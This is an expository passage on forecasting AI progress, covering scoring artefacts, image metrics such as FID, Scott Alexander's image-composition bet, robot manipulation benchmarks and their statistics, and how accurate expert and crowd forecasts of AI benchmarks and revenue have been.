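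Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a whole answer of *k* tokens right is *p*^*k*. In this invented example, each new model makes half as many token errors as the one before:

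| Model | Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 95% | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 77.6% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 88.2% | 68.6% |

The first two models appear unable to produce the 30-token answers, since both would probably score zero on a 200-question test. The score then rises from about 4% to 47% within two generations, although the underlying improvement is perfectly regular. A forecaster who had measured accuracy per token could have predicted the rise.

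Multiple-choice tests can hide progress for a similar reason. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 30% while its most likely wrong answer stays at 35%, its score on that question does not change. The score changes only when the right answer's probability passes 35%.

Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to collect finer measurements, but the jumps can still matter. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so exact match may be the score that matters to the user. Assuming that errors are independent is also unrealistic, because one early mistake in a calculation usually makes the later steps wrong. And a forecaster needs to know in advance which finer measurement will predict the ability. This is hard for a task like planning a research project, which has no fixed answer to compare token by token.

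In the studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, Lourie and colleagues found that loss often fails to predict scores on particular tasks, while the sigmoids that Zhang and colleagues fitted to many models stayed accurate on most benchmarks for a few months. Loss is therefore most useful for predicting an average over many tasks. A forecast for one task needs data on that task, preferably from models that already succeed at it occasionally.

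### Measuring images with one number

For images, the most common measure of progress was for years the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the score used in the comparison of adversarial networks described earlier. To calculate it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. FID then measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

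FID = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵍ|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ᵍ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ᵍ)^½)

Here *μ* is the average of the features and *Σ* describes how they vary together, for real (r) and generated (g) images. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and generated ones have 12 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. A score of zero means the averages and variation match exactly.

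The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* used FID to track image generation on the STL-10 dataset, where the best score had reached 25.4 by 2020. It also warned that such scores are no substitute for human judgement. People can rate images directly, but this is slower and more expensive.

FID has several faults. It cannot distinguish two very different sets of images if their features have the same averages and variation. If half the real images have a feature value of 0 and half have 10, a generator whose values are spread smoothly around 5 with the same standard deviation scores perfectly on that feature, although many of its images resemble neither group. A program that stored and reproduced its training images would also score extremely well. The score also depends on the number of images used, so results from different sample sizes are not comparable.

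FID's most serious fault for forecasting is that it doesn't use the prompt. If someone shuffled a generator's images so that pictures of dogs appeared under requests for boats, the FID would stay the same. By the early 2020s, the main question about image models was whether they could draw what people asked for, and forecasters couldn't predict that from the trend in FID.

### The bet on detailed prompts

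In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, publicly forecast how soon image generators would be able to combine the parts of a complicated prompt correctly, an ability researchers call compositionality. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just appeared, could draw the objects in such a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the user wanted it on a fox. Alexander thought ordinary progress would solve the problem, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor thought it would take something close to human-level AI, and pointed out that Alexander had wrongly expected language models with 100 trillion parameters by about mid-2022.

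They bet $100 on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces. The prompts asked for

- a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman whose shoulder supports a raven with a key in its mouth,
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat,
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert with a bell on its tail,
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and
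- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

The bet's terms were clear by the standards of AI forecasts, but they tested occasional success more than reliability. A model that gets a prompt right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that in September 2022, Google's Parti met two of the prompts within the ten-image limit and a third on its eleventh image.

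In that post, Alexander claimed victory using another Google model, Imagen. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so he replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Many readers disagreed. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its raters check the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's tail was a bell, none thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

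Later tests gave these results:

| Test | Model | Prompts met | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, in retrospect |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Progress was uneven from prompt to prompt. In January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten images but never put the bell on the llama's tail, according to *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, by Surge's head, Edwin Chen. The judging remained a little subjective to the end. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four prompts, but Alexander accepted only three. Gwern accepted the final basketball as red partly because the whole picture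 had a yellow tint.

GPT-4o produced all five winning images at the first attempt, so its success did not depend on the generous ten-image rule. Alexander was right about the direction and won the bet, but his first guess of a few months was much too early. Other forecasters also expected a win too soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90% for a win in 2023 that would satisfy Chen. This did not happen, so the estimate had a squared error of 0.81. Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets, for a squared error of 0.38. These scores make the miss look larger than it was, because DALL-E 3 was only one prompt short and a slightly more lenient judge could have reversed the result.

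### What did the bet show?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

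Contamination may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Marcus found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a new scene of a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and he judged the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. In his tests, the model failed as prompts became more complicated or asked for unusual numbers of body parts. Alexander had found the same limit with a prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he replied that his post had already addressed Marcus's objections.

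The two men were largely answering different questions. The bet was a milestone forecast, and five prompts were enough to resolve it. Compositionality is a broad ability, and testing for mastery of it would require many new prompts of increasing difficulty, kept secret until the test. Scores on such a set would also have given forecasters a trend to extrapolate, which five pass-or-fail results could not provide.

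Marcus predicted that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Image models have continued to improve since he made that prediction. In April 2026, Willison shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, with a police car chasing them. One successful picture is weak evidence of how often the model fails, and Marcus's forecast requires only that failures be easy to find.

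### Moving images

A generated video must also keep a scene consistent over time. A cup must still be there after someone walks in front of it, and a dropped ball must fall. Small error rates compound, as they do in long answers. If each second of video has a 95% chance of being physically correct, independently of the others, a ten-second clip has a 60% chance of containing no errors and a one-minute clip has about 5%.

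Saman Motamed and colleagues tested physical accuracy directly in early 2025 with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed real events, such as objects colliding or liquids flowing, gave video models the beginning of each film, and compared the models' continuations with what happened. The models' physical accuracy was very limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. A forecaster who judged progress by visual quality would therefore have overestimated how well these models could predict events, the ability developers need if they want to use them to train robots.

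Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their video model Veo 3 could do some tasks it had not been specifically trained for. For example, given a picture of a maze and an instruction, it could sometimes generate a video of an object moving along a correct path, and it succeeded more often than the earlier Veo 2. The successes were on selected kinds of problem, often with several attempts allowed. They are an early sign of an ability that may become more reliable, as the first correct cat in a top hat was in 2022, but two versions of one model are too few to predict when that will happen.

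## Can progress in robot manipulation be forecast?

Progress in robot manipulation can be forecast only loosely. Robots have become better at handling objects since 2016, as researchers expected, but some skills have come later than they forecast. The trend is also hard to extend because each laboratory tests its own robots on its own tasks, often with 20 trials or fewer.

### What makes manipulation different

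Small differences in contact can decide whether a robot succeeds. A mug may lift, slip or tip over depending on friction, the angle of the grip and how hard the fingers squeeze. The robot's hand often hides the point of contact from its cameras. People make up for this with touch, but most learned controllers have only camera images and joint readings. Cloth is even harder to handle because a crumpled shirt can take countless shapes and hides much of its own surface.

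Training data is scarce too. The text for language models was already on the internet, but nobody had recorded the joint movements and forces of housework. *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, part of a 2016 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, gave this scarcity as a large part of why deep learning was only beginning to influence robotics. The report suggested that reinforcement learning might help if robots could explore without harming themselves or anyone else.

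Physical trials are slow. If each attempt takes three minutes, including putting the objects back, a robot needs 50 hours for 1,000 attempts. Unlike a bad move in a video game, a failed attempt can also break something.

### From grasping to general-purpose models

In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise a single skill, picking objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months. A neural network learned to predict from the camera image whether a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp, and the robot corrected its movement as it went. The robot failed in about 18% of attempts on unfamiliar objects, compared with 34% for a version that planned its movement once and made no corrections.

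OpenAI avoided collecting real data by training a robot hand in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The simulation kept varying friction, sizes and other conditions to prepare the hand for the real world. In 2019 the hand could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. An ordinary algorithm computed which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. In ten trials with the hardest scrambles, it got at least halfway in six and finished in two. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, partly because data was hard to collect.

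Most leading systems are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model trained on images and text and train it further on robot recordings, so that it turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. People usually make the recordings by steering a robot remotely through the task.

In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Google reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Lee notes that the coding agent Claude Code came five years after GPT-3. The same gap would put equally capable robots around 2028, but they may take longer because, unlike GPT-3's training data, theirs has to be recorded one demonstration at a time.

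Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics followed in March 2025. After extra training on several long, delicate tasks, it succeeded in 79% of trials on average, and in every trial of packing a lunch box. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its π*0.6 model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours without interruption. Letting the model practise on its own and learn from corrections more than doubled the work it did per hour on some of the hardest tasks and cut failures by half or more. These gains are relative, and a forecaster also needs absolute figures, such as the number of shirts folded per hour.

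### The strongest results of 2026

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* claimed a "step-change in generalization". One model matched earlier versions that the company had trained separately for laundry, espresso and box-building. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The company says this matched the success rate of experienced human operators steering this robot through the task for the first time.

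Another test used an air fryer. According to Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, the training data included recordings of one robot closing an appliance and another putting an object in a container, but no complete cooking sequence. The robot got stuck partway when given only a general instruction, and finished after engineers described every step. A success rate on such a task depends on how much help the instructions give. The related recordings also make it debatable whether the task was new. Clubic adds that there is no common method for independently checking the results.

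Even researchers at Physical Intelligence found π0.7 hard to predict. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Ashwin Balakrishna says that when he knew a model's training data well, he could usually guess what it could do, but that recent results had surprised him. Prediction is harder for outsiders because they don't know what is in the data.

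Commercial use provides evidence from outside the laboratory. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes two figures for the earlier π0.6 model to Levine, now a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. The model ran a dry cleaner's laundry robot autonomously 92% of the time, and in a warehouse it packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds. If 92% is a share of working time, people took over for almost five minutes in every hour. The 92% figure doesn't measure how often the robot succeeded or how well it folded.

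A packing company quoted by Physical Intelligence says that each generation from π0 to π0.6 brought a significant improvement, with "no signs of slowing down". The packing company still employs a remote team that steps in when robots fail. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models to their robots. Wataru Nakamura (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, notes that these companies will still have to connect and adjust each robot, test it on site and deal with its failures.

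### Folding laundry and building LEGO

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes two manipulation tasks. One was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The other was to assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The table converts the median answers into dates.

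| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance by 2026, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2018 | About the end of 2021 | 2026 | 55% |
| LEGO | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 57.5% |

As with the Atari question, "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do it within a year. The laundry question required speed but not low cost, so an extremely expensive robot would count. Cost mattered only in the survey's separate definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required machines to be better and cheaper than people.

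The laundry forecast depends heavily on speed. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still called folding a towel one of robots' trickiest tasks in December 2026. Yet in 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley built a robot that folded 50 towels out of 50, at about 25 minutes each. In 2022, a two-armed system called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, or at least 90 seconds per garment, with a 93% success rate. A practised shop worker is much faster, so the task was almost certainly not feasible by the end of 2021, the date by which the median respondent had given it an even chance.

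It is less clear whether this was feasible by 2026. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with people operating the same robot, who were limited by its grippers and had never used it to fold clothes before. A fair test would time the robot and a shop employee folding the same pile of mixed clothes, and have someone judge the folds without knowing who made them. Without such a result, the milestone is best counted as unproven, and the robot is probably too slow to meet it.

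The survey's two ways of asking the question produced forecasts that score very differently. If the task wasn't feasible by 2026, the 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.81 and the 55% forecast has one of 0.30. If it was feasible, the errors are 0.01 and 0.20.

The LEGO milestone also appears unmet. Robots have copied small structures made from a few bricks, but "any LEGO set" includes models with thousands of parts, some of them tiny or flexible. A robot that places each piece correctly 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 500-piece set less than 1% of the time. It would need 99.86% accuracy per piece to have an even chance. A robot that could find and undo its errors could be far less accurate, so recovering from mistakes may matter more than careful placement. The missed milestone is weak evidence against the respondents' forecasts, since they gave it only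 about an even chance by 2026.

### Stanford's forecast for the home

The Stanford panel was cautious about household robots. *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) acknowledged that early expectations of many new uses for home robots "have not materialized", although 16 million Roomba vacuum cleaners were in use. *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) predicted that research with cheap, safe robot arms would eventually be applicable in the home, "perhaps around 2025".

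This forecast was accurate on a lenient reading, since Physical Intelligence's robot folded laundry in an unfamiliar home in November 2025. But it is unclear whether "applicable" requires only a demonstration or a useful robot that families can buy. The AI100 panel's broader forecast, that the typical North American city would have personal robots in 2030, is not yet due.

In 2021, a new panel published annotations to the 2016 text. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa et al., 2021) cites these annotations as evidence of changing views on bias, privacy, security and safety. The annotations could not have shown whether the manipulation forecast was correct, because it still had four years left.

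### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. Its measured success rate is 80%, but its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate the uncertainty. With *s* for the measured rate and *n* for the number of trials, the 95% interval is:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 16 out of 20, this gives 58% to 92%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

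| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

If this year's robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and next year's succeeds in 18, the apparent gain is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. An 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 80% to 90% would require roughly 200 trials of each robot. At three minutes a trial, that is 20 hours of testing for one comparison on one task.

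Different laboratories' results would not be comparable even with more trials. An 80% success rate at folding T-shirts laid flat on a table may require less ability than a 40% rate at folding crumpled shirts from a basket. Lighting, camera positions and grippers also differ between laboratories. Benchmarks for language models at least give every system the same questions.

### Toyota's controlled study

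In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested whether training on many tasks helps a robot with a particular one (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 532 tasks recorded at TRI and data from other laboratories. The models generate movements much as a diffusion model generates images. A model plans 1.6 seconds of movement, the robot carries out the first half, and the model then plans again from new observations.

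The researchers adapted these models to individual tasks and compared them with models trained on a single task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. The evaluators didn't know which model was running. They matched each starting scene to a reference picture overlaid on the live camera image, and tested the models in random order so that changes in lighting would not bias the comparison.

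Models trained on many tasks and then adapted to a new one needed three to five times less task-specific data to match single-task models. On the task of setting a breakfast table, an adapted model that used 15% of the new demonstrations did better than a single-task model that used all of them.

Even 50 trials often left the result uncertain. On five new real-world tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, the adapted models had a statistically higher success rate on only two. A score that gave credit for completed steps distinguished the models on four of the five tasks. The TRI team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. It also found that the way researchers rescaled the data often mattered more than changes to the model's design.

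After the tests, the team discovered that a coding error had incorrectly rescaled some of the training data, though a smaller experiment suggested that the effect was modest. The team also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the study's intervals leave out variation between seeds, which matters greatly in reinforcement learning.

The success rates are of little use for extrapolation. The researchers aimed for tasks on which the models would succeed about half the time, because such tasks best reveal differences between models. If researchers choose tasks this way for every new study, success rates will stay near 50% however good the robots become.

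### Ranking robots without a standard test

RoboArena deals with the lack of a common test by comparing two controllers at a time. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a network of seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two unidentified controllers from the same starting position, and records which did better. In its simplest form, the ranking uses the formula:

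probability that A beats B = σ(*θ*ᴬ − *θ*ᴮ)

Here *θ* is each controller's estimated ability and σ is the logistic function used earlier. A more elaborate version also accounts for task difficulty.

The first test included seven controllers and 612 comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also tried the other five controllers on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from all these trials much better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. This test somewhat favours RoboArena, because those trials used the same tasks and scenes as its comparisons.

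The controllers worked fairly well with new backgrounds and when picking up and placing objects. They did worse with tools, cloth and instructions with several steps, and sometimes froze.

RoboArena's ratings rank controllers against each other but don't measure how often they succeed. Forecasters can track the ratings over time only if older controllers stay in the pool, much as models tested on several language benchmarks link those benchmarks. Wider participation has also brought problems. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not finish their assigned evaluations, and that the site now marks models with few results. The post compares three leaderboards and finds no clear winner. The older π0.5 remains near the top, which would be unusual for an older language model.

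Simulation allows far more trials. In one group of tests on NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 trials, or 23%, and the original π0 in 27, or 6%. NVIDIA says the benchmark ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena does. This makes it a promising source for a time series, but similar rankings don't imply similar success rates, so a model that scores 23% in simulation may score differently on a real table.

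### Does more robot data help predictably?

If robot performance followed a scaling law, a forecaster could estimate how much more data would help before anyone collected it. Radical Ventures (2025), an investment firm, predicted that researchers would find such laws in robotics during 2025. It later graded its prediction as correct, mainly because of a November 2025 post in which the company Generalist AI claimed that performance improved with training data and compute according to a power law.

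Generalist AI said it had trained its model, GEN-0, on about 270,000 hours of manipulation data, roughly 160 times as much as TRI used, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, a tenfold increase in data would take almost five years. The power law described the model's error in predicting recorded movements. It has the same weakness as scaling laws for text, because a model with a small average error can still make one wrong movement and drop the glass.

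TRI's study provides independent but more limited evidence. The researchers trained models on 25%, 50% and 100% of their own tasks, and on all of their tasks plus the outside data. They adapted each model to five new tasks in simulation. Models trained on more data generally completed more of the steps, without sudden jumps. The differences were clearest when the researchers had few demonstrations of the new task. Four amounts of data and one set of simulated tasks can't establish a power law, especially one that extends to 270,000 hours.

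The reports from Physical Intelligence's customers also don't isolate the effect of data, because each generation changed the model and the training method as well. Cheaper sources of data may eventually relieve the shortage. Physical Intelligence found that its models became able to learn from videos of people as they trained on larger and more varied sets of robot data. Such videos can show where a hand moves, but they don't record how hard it presses.

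### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba and served on Stanford's 2016 panel, considers this a fundamental obstacle. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people. He noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. He thinks deep learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and light, and that more video can't supply the missing information about touch because they have nothing comparable for capturing it.

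That same month, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges for robots, including opening a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In December, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved several of these tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. The title of its post refers to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as handling objects, are often harder for machines than chess or algebra.

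The company's robots use simple grippers and cameras, without touch sensors in their fingertips. Their success is good evidence against the view that household manipulation always requires touch. Wrist cameras can partly replace touch by showing when an object bends or slips. But the company trained the model specifically for these tasks after Holson had published them, and his challenge required a film of one success, not a success rate over many attempts. Brooks's claim was also about human dexterity, which includes working quickly and handling a wide range of objects.

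RoboArena's results with cloth and tools fit Brooks's argument, but a shortage of suitable demonstrations could explain them equally well. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical robots on the same demonstrations, one with fingertip sensors and one without, and compare them blind over a few hundred trials. As training data grows, camera-only robots should level off on delicate tasks if lack of touch is the main limit, but keep improving if lack of data is.

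## How accurate have short-term forecasts been?

Short-term forecasts of AI have been accurate on some questions and badly wrong on others. In a large survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecasts were close to the actual scores on most benchmarks in the survey, but the median forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure. Several panels gave low probabilities to results in mathematics that AI systems later achieved. Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated progress, so raising every forecast would not correct the errors.

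The table lists the main forecasts with known outcomes. Earlier sections mentioned two of the sources, the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and the State of AI Report. The others are a contest that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021; the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022; a survey by the website AI Digest; and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

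| Who forecast | When | How far ahead | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | 5.5 years | About 9 of 32 milestones | 10 |
| Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | Under a year | 12.7% on MATH, 57.1% on MMLU | 50.3% and about 68% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | About 3 years | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | About 3 years | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
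| AI Digest's 421 respondents | Around the end of 2024 | 1 year | 40% on FrontierMath, revenue of $16 billion | 40.7% and $30.4 billion |
| LEAP panel | 2025–26 | To the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| State of AI Report | Yearly, 2018–2025 | 1 year | 69 events | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |

### The 2016 survey after five and a half years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, noted that experts expected many of the milestones within a decade, which would allow a test of their reliability. Levermore (2023) tested the forecasts for 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the task, so Levermore checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years, although six and a half had passed since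 the survey.

By his count, AI systems had publicly achieved ten of the tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and the median forecasts implied about nine. The totals were close, but AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The experts' Brier score was 0.19, similar to Brundage's 0.21 for 2017, though the questions were different. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so giving every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, but by this comparison the experts were only slightly better at telling which tasks would come first than if they had given every task the same chance.

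Levermore also tested whether later or earlier dates would have been more accurate. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.21. The first result is partly due to his method. He gave each task the last probability whose date had passed, and most tasks had a probability at the five-year mark. Stretching five years to six moves that date past the cut-off, so a 50% forecast can drop to 10%. So the experts' timing was probably less precise than the test suggests.

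### Two panels that missed the rise in mathematics

In August 2021, Steinhardt opened a contest in which forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two image and video benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer. The best score on it was 6.9% when the contest opened.

The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, which would have been a rise of 0.67 in log-odds. The actual score was 50.3%, a rise of 2.61, nearly four times as much. The MMLU result was also far in the tail of their forecasts. They somewhat underestimated progress on the video benchmark and overestimated progress on images altered to fool a neural network.

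Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, so the MATH forecast would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a good record to forecast the score for 2026, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, an error of several years that a one-day difference cannot explain. Hypermind also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made the MMLU miss look worse.

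The next round of forecasts, for June 2023, was more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did about equally well, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. People who had seen one surprise and had more results to extrapolate from could therefore forecast the same benchmarks well.

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

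| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the squared errors are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the maximum of 1. Despite their good general record, the superforecasters also had difficulty with MATH, partly because they had missed recent news about the state of the art. Their first forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score that Google's model had just reached.

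Although the experts did better on AI, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 questions with known outcomes. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts in both fields predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, so some of the AI experts' success may reflect optimism about their own technology more than insight into it.

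In both groups, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a program, so its performance here doesn't show that it would have predicted the Olympiad result. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not beat the program either.

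### What forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest recruited most of its respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of the public. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. In the table, Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

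| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

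The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but the survey's timing probably helped. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered afterwards had to predict a much smaller rise. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, had answered about a week before the announcement. In the review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, FrontierMath is the only benchmark she clearly underestimated.

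Respondents overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. In log-odds, this error (0.55) was about as large as the 13-point error on OSWorld (0.57). Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10% of the questions. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation, but still an incomplete one, because the models Epoch ran had together solved 87% of the questions.

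On Cybench, some respondents thought the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would draw more scrutiny.

Revenue was the largest miss, mainly because respondents underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and outcome.

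Cotra came third in the survey even though she predicted revenue of only $17 billion. She overestimated progress on most benchmarks and underestimated commercial use, which she noted was the reverse of the errors people usually attribute to AI forecasts.

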